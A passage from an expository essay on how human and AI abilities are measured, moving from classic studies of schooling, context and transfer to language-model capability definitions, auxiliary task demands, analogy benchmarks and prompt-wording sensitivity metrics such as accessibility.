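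Unschooled farmers did no better when the researchers replaced coloured triangles and squares with red and yellow kernels of maize, which the farmers handled all the time. This is evidence against the explanation that unschooled people do poorly because they find the materials strange. Cole and colleagues therefore argued that a task can be unfamiliar in other ways. People may know the objects but not be used to the operation, or know both without knowing what a good answer looks like. They give the example of a carpenter who can measure, cut and nail but has never learned how a bureau fits together.

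They also admitted that their results could be explained equally well by schools teaching general skills for processing information. A better question can bring out an ability that a person already has, as it did with the Kpelle man, but not a skill the person never learned.

### Thirty-one buses, remainder 12

Schooling can also hinder problem solving. In the early 1980s, the National Assessment of Educational Progress, which tests samples of pupils across the United States, asked 13-year-olds how many buses the army would need to carry 1,128 soldiers if each bus held 36. Dividing 1,128 by 36 gives 31 with a remainder of 12, so the army needs 32 buses.

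About 70% of the pupils did the right division, but only 23% gave the correct answer, 32. Another 29% answered "31 remainder 12", and 18% answered 31, which would leave 12 soldiers behind. The pupils probably knew that "31 remainder 12" could not be a number of buses, but years of word problems seem to have taught them to pull the numbers out of the story, calculate and write down the result.

Thomas DeFranco and Frances Curcio tested this explanation in 1997 with 20 sixth-graders. In a school-style interview about a similar problem, only two gave a sensible whole number of buses. The researchers later had the pupils order minivans by telephone for a class outing, and 16 ordered a sensible number. The sample was small and the tasks were not identical, but arithmetic alone can't explain such a large change.

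Carraher and Schliemann, who ran the Recife study, are more forgiving. They write that 7.3 buses is in a sense a true answer, even though everyone laughs at it. Learning mathematics often means setting common sense aside for a while and following the logic. Pupils who stopped to ask what every symbol stood for would make slow progress in algebra. In the army bus problem, the pupils' mistake was not going back to the story at the end.

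### Telling the causes apart

These experiments point to four causes, and each suggests a different remedy.

| Cause of the difference | Example | Change that helped |
|---|---|---|
| The setting triggers a different method | Card puzzle | A rule to enforce in a bar |
| The person misreads what the tester wants | Rows of counters, Kpelle sorting | An apparent accident, a question about fools |
| The format adds work | Mammogram problem | Counts instead of percentages |
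| School habits suppress sense-making | Army buses | Ordering vehicles by telephone |

The causes can overlap. A pupil who answers "31 remainder 12" may also have guessed, not unreasonably, that the teacher wants to see a remainder. But the causes are worth separating because they have different implications for a person who failed. Someone who misread the question had the ability all along, and a clearer question should reveal it. If a story triggered a special method, though, succeeding with the story may not mean that the person can do the general task.

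Hints did not help the Indian market children, so a difference in method, together with the extra demands of school notation, fits their results better than a misread question does. No single experiment can show which cause is at work for every child, because one may be confused by the question while another has never learned the method.

### The dispute over transfer

Psychologists use the word "transfer" for applying in one setting what was learned in another. Some take the experiments above, along with the market studies, as evidence that there is much less transfer than schools assume.

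The anthropologist Jean Lave tested the arithmetic of tailors in Monrovia, the capital of Liberia. Some of her problems came from the tailors' daily work, such as measuring waists, and others resembled school exercises. According to Cole and colleagues, years of tailoring best predicted success on the tailoring problems, and years of schooling best predicted success on the school problems. Neither predicted success on problems unlike those in either setting, even though the materials were familiar and the operations were the same.

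Lave's research group later followed people in California through supermarkets and kitchens. One man on a diet needed three-quarters of two-thirds of a cup of cottage cheese. He had taken a calculus course, but instead of working out that 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2, he measured out two-thirds of a cup, turned it onto a chopping board, patted it into a circle, marked a cross on it and took away one quarter.

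John Seely Brown, Allan Collins and Paul Duguid used this story in *Situated Cognition and the Culture of Learning* (1989) to argue that knowledge is partly a product of the activity and culture in which people use it. On this view, the measuring cup and chopping board are part of how the dieter thinks, and a school that teaches fractions without such activity mainly teaches pupils how to do school exercises. Brown and colleagues wanted schools to be more like apprenticeships, in which beginners learn by taking part in real work.

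This explains why the tailors' skills closely matched what they practised, and why some pupils answered the army problem with a remainder. It also explains why testers so often change a task by accident when they move it from one setting to another.

John Anderson, Lynne Reder and Herbert Simon replied in *Situated Learning and Education* (1996). They accepted that some skills are tied to the setting where people learned them, but denied that all skills must be. A failure to transfer a skill, even in many experiments, does not show that transfer is impossible. Transfer depends on how much the two tasks have in common, how well the person learned the first one, and how the teacher taught it.

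One of their examples was an experiment that Charles Judd described in 1908. Boys threw darts at an underwater target, which appeared to be in the wrong place because water bends light. Some of the boys had learned about this bending beforehand. Both groups did about equally well at the depth where they had practised, but when the experimenters moved the target to a new depth, the boys who had learned the principle adjusted much better. Abstract teaching had made the skill easier to transfer, which is evidence against the view that pupils should learn only through practice.

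Experiments on analogy also support Anderson and his co-authors, but show how easily people miss a connection. Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak asked students how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays without harming the healthy tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Roughly one in ten students thought of this unaided. About three in ten did after reading a story about a general who split up his army to attack a fortress along several roads. When the researchers added that the story might help, around three-quarters succeeded, so many students had the solution in memory but didn't use it without a hint.

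Children can also use skills from the market in school. In *Candy Selling and Math Learning*, Saxe compared 23 Brazilian candy sellers, aged 10 to 12 and with little schooling, with 37 children of the same age and schooling who did not sell. He asked, for example, whether a seller would make more profit by charging 200 cruzeiros for one sweet or 500 for three. The first price is better, because three sweets at 200 each bring in 600. The sellers were much better at such comparisons than the other children. Sellers who also went to school used their street methods on school problems.

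Transfer between distant subjects is harder to achieve. Gilbert and Kim (2026) report in *Mapping the Mechanisms of Interdisciplinary Learning Transfer from Reading to Math Achievement* that reviews of music lessons and other kinds of training reach conflicting conclusions, and that several find little or no effect on distant skills. But in a trial they studied, which randomly assigned 30 American schools, children who spent three years on a reading programme built around science and social studies later had higher mathematics scores than children who got only one year of it.

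About half of that gain came from better reading, which makes sense because the mathematics test consisted mostly of word problems. Some of the children may have become better at mathematics, and some may only have become better at reading the questions. Anderson and his colleagues could rightly cite the trial as evidence that skills transfer when two tasks share elements, and Brown and colleagues could rightly reply that the test measured a particular kind of schoolwork.

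The two sides are closer than they appear. Lave and her allies are persuasive about what people do when nobody has helped them connect two settings, and Anderson and his co-authors are persuasive about what teaching can add. The study of tailors doesn't show that general skills can't be taught, and the darts experiment doesn't show that people will use any well-taught skill wherever it is useful.

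Carraher and Schliemann took a position between the two. They still think that everyday experience gives children a foundation for mathematics, but point out that people may never notice a principle their work doesn't require, such as that the order of multiplication makes no difference. A vendor who multiplies by repeated addition can easily price three items at 50 cruzeiros each, but may take a long time to price 50 items at three cruzeiros each. A child who knows that 50 × 3 equals 3 × 50 can add three 50s in both cases.

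Carraher and Schliemann also reject the idea that schools should copy the market, and prefer problems that mean something to the pupils, whether or not the problems are realistic. A classroom shop has different purposes from a real one, as the Delhi pupils' struggles with plastic vegetables suggest.

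## What it means to say that a model has a capability

The researchers in Kolkata and Delhi could report that a child priced vegetables correctly but failed at long division, and they did not have to decide what the child was "really" able to do. People who test AI models have a harder time avoiding that question, because they can change a model's prompt, tools and budget and get a different score each time. They may have to decide, for example, whether a model can solve a problem if it succeeds with one prompt and fails with nine others.

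### Succeeding when it tries

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin argue in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that a model can do X when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". They reach this definition by correcting simpler ones.

To have a capability, a model must succeed reliably across a range of questions. One success is not enough, because a program that picks every token at random will occasionally answer 57 when someone asks for 23 + 34, and nobody would say it can add. Harding and Sharadin set no threshold, because the right one depends on the ability. For a harmful ability such as producing hate speech, even one situation in which the model does it may be a concern.

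A model can also fail because of poor conditions. Harding and Sharadin imagine a man who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. He makes mistakes in bad light but still has the ability. They therefore require a model to succeed reliably only under some set of "background conditions". For a language model, these include the prompt, the method of choosing tokens, the tools and any filters on the output. These conditions are nearly the same as the configuration, except that the marking rule belongs to the definition of X.

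Even reliable success doesn't prove capability, because Kevin may have memorised which of these particular vases are forgeries. A model told to output 57 whatever the question will answer 23 + 34 correctly without adding anything. BERT, an older language model, scored well on tests of whether one statement follows from another, but it relied largely on shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. When researchers wrote examples on which the shortcuts gave wrong answers, its performance fell.

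The word "tried" is there to exclude such cases. In full, the definition says that model M can do X if and only if there are background conditions B under which the following holds reliably across questions:

if the best explanation of M's output is that it was directed at X, then M succeeds at X.

This does not require the model to have intentions. Harding and Sharadin suggest testing whether a model is attempting a task by changing the input in two ways. If the problem is 23 + 34, the answer should change when the tester replaces 23 with 24, but stay the same when the tester asks for "the sum of 23 and 34". The model instructed to output 57 fails the first check because it would also give 57 for 24 + 34.

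A tester using this method asks the model many questions, discards the outputs that were not attempts, and calculates the success rate on the rest. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 requests to write malicious software and produces working software in nine of the other ten. Its raw success rate is 9%, but its success rate on the ten attempts is 90%.

Developers commonly use post-training to reward a model for refusing harmful requests, and this distinction helps explain the effect. Harding and Sharadin argue that such training mostly changes how often the model tries, not how well it does when it tries. They point out that users can often get around the refusals with a clever prompt or undo them with a little more training. The distinction also applies to prompts. Solved examples may get the model to attempt the right task, whereas an instruction to reason step by step improves its chances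 of succeeding once it does.

### Problems with "tried"

Harding and Sharadin raise a difficulty for their own account by imagining refusal training so effective that no prompt could ever get the model to produce hate speech. Most people would then say that the model had lost the ability, but it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. Philosophers know the same problem from human cases, such as a person who could dance if trying to dance didn't make her too nervous to move properly. One possible repair is to say that a model can do X only if some action actually open to it would lead to X. Harding and Sharadin suggest measuring how open an action is to a language model by the probability that the model produces text that carries it out.

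Harding and Sharadin's test for attempts has another weakness. Suppose a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" and 56 to "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" The answer changed when it should have stayed the same, so neither output counts as an attempt, and the tester discards both. Removing inconsistent answers before counting can hide unreliability that a user would want to know about. Harding and Sharadin partly guard against this by warning that the evidence gets weaker as the tester discards more outputs. Reporting the share of discarded outputs next to the success rate would be better still.

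For some abilities, such as translation, it is also hard to find a change that shouldn't matter, because almost any change to a sentence can affect its translation. And testers can't tell two abilities apart from behaviour alone if both would produce the same outputs in every situation. Harding and Sharadin accept that testers may sometimes have to examine the model's internal workings instead.

Another problem is deciding what counts as part of the model. Harding and Sharadin treat only the network as the model, but allow that a very complex scaffold creates a new one. This convention is sensible, but it means two people can agree on every test result and still disagree about whether "the model" has the capability, because only one of them counts the scaffold as part of it.

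### Failing for the wrong reasons

Testers who apply the definition look for conditions in which the model succeeds, but the definition doesn't specify what might be preventing success. Millière and Rathkopf distinguish three kinds of "auxiliary factors" that can make a model fail at a task even when it has the underlying competence.

The most familiar are auxiliary demands, like the percentages in the mammogram problem. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, compared two ways of finding out whether a model can tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. One pair of sentences was "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". The obvious method is to show the model both and ask which is more grammatical. But a language model also gives a probability to every possible next token, and multiplying these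 probabilities along a sentence gives the probability of the whole sentence. So the researchers can skip the question and check whether

P(Rachelle had bought that chair) > P(Rachelle had bought that chairs).

Hu and Frank tested 13 open models with between 1 billion and 70 billion weights. The models generally did better when the researchers compared probabilities than when they asked the models the question. Two families of models scored close to chance on the question. Hu and Frank expected the gap to be larger for smaller models, because extra demands tend to trip up younger children more than older ones. They found this pattern for grammar, for predicting the last word of a passage, and for number puzzles, where they compared choosing an answer with producing one. On a fourth task, which used trick questions that invite a quick wrong answer, the pattern was not statistically clear.

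Hu and Frank say that a test with fewer auxiliary demands is purer, not necessarily easier. Removing a confusing story from an arithmetic test makes it purer, while using smaller numbers makes it easier. Comparing probabilities better shows what a model has learned about English grammar, but someone who wants a model to correct essays needs one that can answer questions about grammar.

The linguist Roni Katzir rejects this way of thinking. According to Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, he argues that when language models fail, "it is their competence that is at fault". A person who stumbles over a long sentence can recover with more time, but Katzir holds that extra time and resources do not help a language model. This is wrong as a general claim, because many models do much better when they can write out their reasoning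 first, although their weights stay the same.

Millière and Rathkopf's second factor is limits on computation while the model is answering. Their example is an experimental model that can repeat its internal calculations before it produces a word. In one test, the model had to fill in what was too big in a sentence about a person who made lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars. It favoured "jars" after a few repetitions but switched to the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more. It wrote down no intermediate steps, so the improvement came from the extra computation alone. The Delhi schoolchildren who could price vegetables only with pen and paper were in a similar position.

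The third factor is interference between mechanisms inside the model. Researchers led by Neel Nanda trained a small network on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 makes 2. The network first memorised the sums in its training data. It then developed a general method for solving new ones, but the memorised answers kept disrupting its results until further training removed them.

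Millière and Rathkopf say that the network had the competence before the clean-up. Harding and Sharadin's definition seems to imply that it didn't yet have the capability, if no prompt or other outside condition would have made it succeed reliably. Further training would have helped, but on their view training produces a different model. Part of a network can work before the whole network does. For most practical purposes, a tester needs to know what the whole network can do, though someone forecasting what it will do after more training has reason to care about the part.

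### Fair comparisons

Auxiliary demands are especially misleading when researchers compare models with people, because the two may face different ones. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute about nested sentences such as "The dogs that the cat that the boys feed chases bark", in which each verb has to agree with the right noun. Yair Lakretz and colleagues found that people handled difficult sentences of this kind better than language models. Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, whereas the models had seen the sentences without any introduction. When he put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than those the people had seen.

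A critic who discounts the models' improvement on the grounds that the examples taught them the task has to discount the people's scores too, because the same objection applies to the training that the people received.

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) argues for "species-fair" tests. He recommends giving machines the constraints people face, giving people the constraints machines face, or adapting the task to each. For instance, an image program may have to choose from a fixed list of labels while a person can call an object anything, so if their answers differ, the list may be the reason.

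Firestone borrows the idea from research on infants and animals. Babies may drop their toys because they can't control their hands well, not because they don't understand gravity. Psychologists therefore tested infants with puppet shows, and the infants stared longer at objects that floated without support than at objects resting on a surface. A fair test can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees don't learn to speak, possibly because of their vocal tracts, so researchers raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky among people and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar.

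### Analogies in a scrambled alphabet

The best-documented argument over auxiliary demands in language models began with *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022), which reported that OpenAI's GPT-3 matched or surpassed people on most of the paper's analogy problems. In one type of problem, the solver sees a b c d change to a b c e and has to change i j k l in the same way. Most people answer i j k m.

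GPT-3 might have met many such puzzles in its training data. To make that exposure less helpful, Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, scrambled the alphabet, so that the letter after d was no longer e. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used 28 alphabets with between 2 and 20 letters moved, as well as others made of symbols. The prompt always showed the alphabet in full.

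On the simplest problems, people did about equally well with all the alphabets, while the models got worse as the alphabets became stranger. Averaged over all the alphabets, including the ordinary one, people solved 75% of these problems, GPT-3 49% and GPT-4 45%. On the hardest problems, both people and models did badly with every alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked the robustness of human analogy-making.

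Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the scrambled alphabet also required a model to work out positions in an unfamiliar list, for example to find the letter two places after k. Language models were known to be bad at counting. When the researchers let GPT-4 write and run code, it used code to look up the positions of letters, without being told to, and did about as well as people. Without code, it did significantly worse.

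This is good evidence that GPT-4's failures did not come from a general inability to solve analogies. It is weaker evidence that counting was the obstacle, because the researchers changed more than the tool. They instructed GPT-4 without code to give only the answer, while GPT-4 with code usually wrote out long reasoning, which could partly explain the improvement. Lewis and Mitchell had also tested whether the models could name the letter before or after a given one in a changed alphabet, and the models were generally good at this. Their result makes the counting explanation less convincing for problems that involve only neighbouring letters, but doesn't refute it, since a whole problem takes several such steps.

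In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave the scrambled-alphabet problems to five newer models. Each model answered 600 problems based on neighbouring letters and 600 based on letters two places apart.

| Model | Neighbouring letters | Two places apart |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.17% | 97.33% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.50% | 85.33% |
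| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.67% | 76.00% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.33% | 62.67% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.67% | 29.50% |

In the earlier research, people averaged 51.5% on the harder set. Four of the five models beat that average, and one fell well short of it. It is therefore no longer plausible that language models as a class can't do these problems. GPT-5.4 scored 89.33% on the neighbouring letters with low reasoning effort, so the reasoning setting alone accounted for about ten points of its score.

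The models' ranking is less certain than it looks in the table, because Long and colleagues ran the other four only at their default settings. They also used a single scrambled alphabet, which had been circulating since Hodel and West's work, so newer models may have seen it in training. We also can't tell from these results what GPT-4 could do in 2024, since that was a different model.

### When an excuse becomes a test

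An appeal to hidden competence can excuse any failure. If a model fails a task, someone who believes it has the capability can blame the wording. If new wording doesn't help, they can blame the budget, then the tools, then some factor nobody has thought of yet. The claim that the model has the capability is worthless if no result could count against it.

The remedy is to require the defender to make a prediction that could turn out wrong. Webb and colleagues did this when they named counting as the obstacle and gave GPT-4 a way around it. If GPT-4 had still failed, that would have been evidence against their explanation. The researchers in India had tested their explanations in the same way when they offered the working children money, praise and hints.

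A stricter version of the experiment with GPT-4 would change one thing at a time. The researchers could let the model reason at length without code, or print each letter's position beside it so that the model doesn't have to count. They could also test counting separately, to see whether the model fails at counting on the same problems where it fails at the analogy. As a control, they could give the printed positions to a model that can't solve analogies in the ordinary alphabet. If that model then succeeded, the positions would be supplying part of the solution as well as removing the need to count.

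Millière and Rathkopf think the most direct evidence comes from looking inside the model, as with the network that learned to add. However, they warn that a mechanism found in a network may contribute little to what the network does. A mechanism supports a claim of hidden competence only if switching it off or strengthening it changes the results.

Someone who blames a model's failures on the test should at some point accept that the model lacks the capability. Chimpanzees can't speak, but the chimpanzee Nim was taught sign language and still didn't learn grammar. Firestone concludes, with suitable caution, that we can feel safer in saying that chimpanzees lack the competence. If a model keeps failing after testers have removed every obstacle that anyone has good reason to suspect, we should draw the same conclusion about the model and be just as open to revising it.

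### Some configurations or most

Much of the disagreement about what a model "can" do disappears once people say which of two things they mean. One is that the model succeeds under some configuration, and the other is that it succeeds under most of them. In the notation for scores from the first section, where S(m, T, c) is the score of model m on benchmark T with configuration c, these claims depend on different quantities:

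- best case: the highest value of S(m, T, c) over all the configurations considered
- typical case: the average of S(m, T, c), with each configuration weighted by how often people use it

Suppose a model scores 90% with one prompt and 20% with each of nine others. Its best case is 90%. If people use all ten prompts equally often, its typical case is (90 + 9 × 20) / 10 = 27%.

A model's best-case performance is what someone could get out of it with enough skill and patience, and this is what matters when the capability is dangerous. A hospital that wants a model to summarise patients' notes should care far more about typical performance, which is what an ordinary user should expect. Accessibility, the probability of success across wordings with the same meaning, measures one form of typical performance.

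Harding and Sharadin's definition describes the best case, since it requires only one set of conditions in which the model is reliable. They likewise recommend comparing models under the conditions that suit each one, instead of giving them all the same prompt. This is fair when testers want to know which model is the most capable, but to learn which will work best in a product with a fixed prompt, they should use that prompt for every model. Harding and Sharadin allow for this too, through narrower claims about what a model can do in a particular setting.

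Testers can easily overstate a model's best-case performance. If they try a hundred prompts on a small set of questions, one prompt will probably do well by luck. They should run the winning prompt on new questions before reporting its score.

### Where people are a poor guide

The ideas of competence and auxiliary demands carry over from people to models, but several assumptions that work for people don't.

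*A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* points out that researchers can put an algorithm through many trials without worrying about fatigue. They can also give a model the same problem a thousand times from a fresh start, which is impossible with a child because people get tired, bored and nervous, and remember the last attempt. This lets researchers separate the effect of a prompt from chance much better than the Recife researchers could with five vendors.

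Cheap retries also change what a low success rate means. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.02 and k = 100, the chance of at least one success is about 87%. A 2% success rate would be too low for a locksmith, but a program that finds a working attack once in 50 attempts could be very useful to a criminal, though only if the criminal can tell which attempt worked.

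Developers can also train a model further, and so can anyone who has downloaded its weights. A market child would need months of teaching to master long division. Harding and Sharadin count the retrained model as a new one, but suggest that if very little training produces an ability, this is indirect evidence that the original model already had it. The amount of computing needed could even measure how hard the ability is to bring out.

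Models can also be sensitive to changes that people barely notice. Lewis and Mitchell asked people and models to find the pattern in a grid of numbers and fill in the missing one. In the original puzzles, the gap was always in the bottom right corner. When the researchers moved it, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81% to 48%, while people scored 72% on the original puzzles and 77% on the altered ones. GPT-4 could correctly say where the gap was in all nine positions they checked, so a failure to locate it doesn't explain the drop. In another test, GPT-4 had to decide which of two stories was the better analogy to a third. GPT-4 chose correctly on 16 of 18 problems when the correct story came first, but on only 11 when it came second.

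GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may cope better with these particular changes. But the results show that testers have to check a model for some abilities that they could safely assume in a person. For example, a teacher who sees a pupil fill in the bottom right corner of several grids can assume that the pupil could fill in the top left corner too.

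## The wording and story of the question

Rewording a question usually hurts a model's performance less than moving the gap in a number grid hurt GPT-4's, but testers can't avoid the problem, because every question needs some wording and a benchmark normally uses only one. If a model would have failed a paraphrase of the same question, its score is a misleading guide to how well it will work for users. The most alarming results come from models that few people still use, so it matters which of those results hold for current models.

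### Why the answer shifts when the meaning doesn't

A language model calculates the probability of each possible next token from the exact tokens in the prompt, with no separate step that works out what a question means and discards the wording. "What is the capital of Australia?" and "Which city is Australia's capital?" therefore lead to slightly different calculations. Training brings the results closer together, because texts with the same meaning tend to continue in the same way, but it doesn't guarantee that the results match.

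Whether rewording a question changes the answer depends on how close the alternatives are in probability. Suppose a model gives the correct answer, "Canberra", a probability of 48% and "Sydney" 45%. A tester who always takes the most probable token gets Canberra, but if a paraphrase shifts three percentage points from Canberra to Sydney, the tester gets Sydney. Had the probabilities been 95% and 2%, the same shift would not have changed the answer. We should expect wording to matter most for questions at the edge of a model's ability, and very little for those that are very easy or far too hard for it.

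Small shifts can also grow over a long solution, because a model builds each step on the tokens it has already written. A different word near the start may lead to a different method and a different answer.

### Colons, capitals and 76 points

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, kept the words of each task but made slight changes to the layout, such as the punctuation after a label like "Passage", the capitalization, the spacing, and whether letters or Roman numerals marked the options. They measured the spread, which is a model's accuracy with its best layout minus its accuracy with its worst. For LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, the spread on one task reached 76 percentage points.

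That figure is an extreme, and the median spread over 53 tasks and several models was 7.5 points. But even a few points can change which model looks better. When either the 13-billion-weight or the 70-billion-weight version of LLaMA-2 beat the other by at least two points in one layout, there was a 14% chance that it would lose by at least two points in another. Testers couldn't solve this by using one good layout for every model, because a layout that suited one model often didn't suit another.

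In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of this sensitivity comes from rigid scoring. Sclar and colleagues had mostly compared the probabilities that a model gave to the permitted answers, without reading a written response. They also tried another rigid rule, checking whether the response began with the expected answer, and found even larger spreads.

To test their explanation, Hua and colleagues gave seven models questions from six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates that varied the instructions and how they asked for an answer. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science benchmark, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates when it was scored by the probabilities it assigned to the answers. When another language model instead judged whether Gemma-2's written answers matched the correct ones, the standard deviation in accuracy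 across templates fell from 28 percentage points to half a point. The ranking of the four open models also became much steadier.

On a mathematics benchmark, an ordinary marking program did about as well as the language model judge, because it recognised different ways of writing the same expression. So the remedy is accurate marking, with or without a language model.

This is a strong objection to the largest spreads but weaker evidence that models have stopped reacting to wording. When people marked the answers to a sample of 50 questions from each benchmark, all 12 templates led to the same mark on only 73% of the questions, and on 52% for GPQA-Diamond, the hard science benchmark. A model's overall score can stay almost the same while its marks on individual questions change, if the gains and losses cancel out. The templates also did not change the wording of the question itself.

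### How accessible is a question?

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reworded the questions themselves and found the same pattern. Across 13 models, paraphrasing typically changed overall accuracy by no more than five percentage points, but some models' marks changed on more than a fifth of the questions.

In a larger study, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, introduced accessibility as a measure. For question q, model m and configuration c, they define it as:

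A_q(m, c) = P(m answers q correctly under c, given a random wording with the same meaning)

Only the wording of the question varies, while the tools, the instructions and the rest of the configuration stay fixed. Nobody can list every possible wording, so the researchers estimate accessibility from a sample. If a model answers six out of eight wordings correctly, its estimated accessibility on that question is 0.75. They sort the questions into three groups:

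- reliable: the model succeeds with every wording tried
- brittle: it succeeds with some wordings and fails with others
- absent: it fails with every wording tried

They also use accessibility to calculate how a model would do if it faced k randomly chosen wordings of each question. Access@k is the chance that it succeeds at least once, and Reliable@k is the chance that it succeeds every time:

Access@k = average over questions of 1 − (1 − A_q)^k

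Reliable@k = average over questions of (A_q)^k

Two imaginary models would each score about 50% on an ordinary benchmark. One has an accessibility of 0.5 on every question, and the other has an accessibility of 1 on half of the questions and 0 on the rest.

| Accessibility | Access@5 | Reliable@5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 on every question | 1 − 0.5⁵ = 97% | 0.5⁵ = 3% |
| 1 on half, 0 on half | 50% | 50% |

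A programmer who can test each answer would do better with the first model, because they can rephrase the request until an answer passes. The second model would be safer for a company that sends answers straight to customers, especially if the company can find out which half of the questions not to give it.

### What the measurements show

Faghih and colleagues tested 18 to 21 models on each of six benchmarks. Most were open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and the newest was OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Mini. Another OpenAI model paraphrased the questions by changing their structure or tone. The researchers removed near copies and used additional models to check that the paraphrases kept the original meaning. This left each question with at least five wordings, and usually seven to ten.

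The table gives the figure for the median model in each column.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, original wording | Reliable questions | Brittle questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 2.9% | 0.5% | 6.0% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 49.3% | 18.5% | 55.0% |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 93.8% | 77.8% | 19.7% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 84.0% | 68.9% | 23.6% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 70.6% | 46.1% | 37.0% |
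| BFCL (use of software tools) | 74.2% | 58.2% | 23.5% |

On MMLU, the median model got about 71% of the questions right in their original wording but only 46% right in every wording. Rewording changes the result on few SimpleQA questions because these models get most of them wrong however they are worded. On TruthfulQA, the original wording was also often unrepresentative. For about 15% of the questions, the median model's result on the original wording was the opposite of its result on most of the wordings.

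Real models with similar averages can differ as the two imaginary models do. On BFCL, GPT-5.4-Mini and the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B had nearly equal average accessibility, but GPT-5.4-Mini was 9.6 points ahead on Reliable@5 and 6.8 points behind on Access@5.

The researchers found 118 pairs of models whose average accessibility differed by at most two points. In 53% of these pairs, the two measures put the models in opposite orders. This sounds more dramatic than it is. With two wordings, the measures always add up to twice the average accessibility, because

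[1 − (1 − A)²] + A² = 2A.

If two models have the same average, the one that scores higher on Access@2 must score lower on Reliable@2 by the same amount. We should therefore expect some reversals at k = 5, and the models differed by more than two points on both measures in only 11 of the 118 pairs. A buyer choosing between two similar models should look at the measure that fits the intended use, but the difference will often be small.

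### Separating wording from chance

Because models often pick their tokens partly at random, some questions might look sensitive to wording by chance. Faghih and colleagues tested this with four models and about 400 questions from three benchmarks. They put each question in seven wordings and sampled five answers to each wording. They could then compare how often two answers received different marks when the wording was the same and when it was different.

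In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, changing the wording caused more disagreement than resampling the same wording. Qwen3-8B's marks on TruthfulQA differed in 6.6% of repeated samples but in 17.2% of comparisons between wordings. The exception was LLaMA-3.1 8B on SimpleQA, which answered only about 1% correctly, so its marks had little room to vary.

Using a different wording for each of five attempts, instead of repeating one wording five times, raised the chance of at least one success by 1.1 to 9.7 points and lowered the chance of five successes by 0.5 to 11.3 points. Testers who repeat the same prompt will therefore tend to underestimate what a persistent user could get out of a model and overestimate how reliable it is for people who use their own wording.

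The brittle shares still need some caution, because one failure among seven or more wordings is enough to make a question brittle. When people checked the paraphrases of GSM8K, they disagreed with the automatic check on 2.3% of them. If that many paraphrases really had changed the question, and each question had six, then about

1 − 0.977⁶ = 13%

of the questions would have at least one faulty paraphrase. Not every fault would lead to a wrong answer, and the people may sometimes have been mistaken. But faulty paraphrases could account for a noticeable part of the 19.7% brittle share on GSM8K. The servers that run the models add a little noise too, even when they always choose the most probable token. On TruthfulQA, a similar calculation gives about 15%, which is far too low to explain a brittle share of 55%.

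### Larger models and reasoning

Larger models were generally more consistent across paraphrases. On GSM8K, moving up one size within a model family raised the reliable share from 68% to 81% on average, and accuracy from 88% to 95%. A benchmark score can therefore understate an improvement, because it doesn't count gains on paraphrases of questions the model already answered correctly in their original wording.

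Reasoning before answering had mixed effects on reliability. Faghih and colleagues compared six sizes of Qwen3 with thinking mode on and off. Thinking mode raised the average reliable share on GSM8K from 70.5% to 78.3%. On MMLU, it lowered the reliable share from 51.6% to 40.6%, although accuracy fell by only three points.

There is less evidence about the strongest models of 2026, but it suggests that rewording rarely lowers their scores by much. *Magenta* (2026) reports that paraphrasing problems from that year's AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, lowered the accuracy of K2-Horizon-375B from 90.0% to 86.7%, and that of a version with 7 billion weights from 80% to 70%. If the test used the competition's usual 30 problems, these drops are one and three problems. Both versions solved every problem in either wording when connected to a program that checks proofs.

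Two studies of models' choices rather than their skills are also reassuring. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) found that paraphrasing changed five leading models' moral judgments less than older research would have predicted. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found no statistically reliable change in four models' decisions across 262 reworded questions about whom or what to deal with first. We can't infer from either result whether a model would solve a reworded problem correctly.

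In contrast, *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) found that larger models in the same family tended to be more sensitive to the wording of an instruction. It tested models that take in both images and text and judge how well a robot has carried out the instruction. Reasoning made GPT-5.1 steadier but Claude Sonnet 4.6 less steady. Testers therefore should not assume that greater size or more reasoning will always reduce this sensitivity, and they have to try several wordings for each new kind of task.

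### Logic with believable and unbelievable conclusions

A tester can also change the people, objects or numbers in the story while keeping the steps of the solution the same. This can greatly affect how well people do, as it did when the card puzzle was about underage drinkers instead of vowels.

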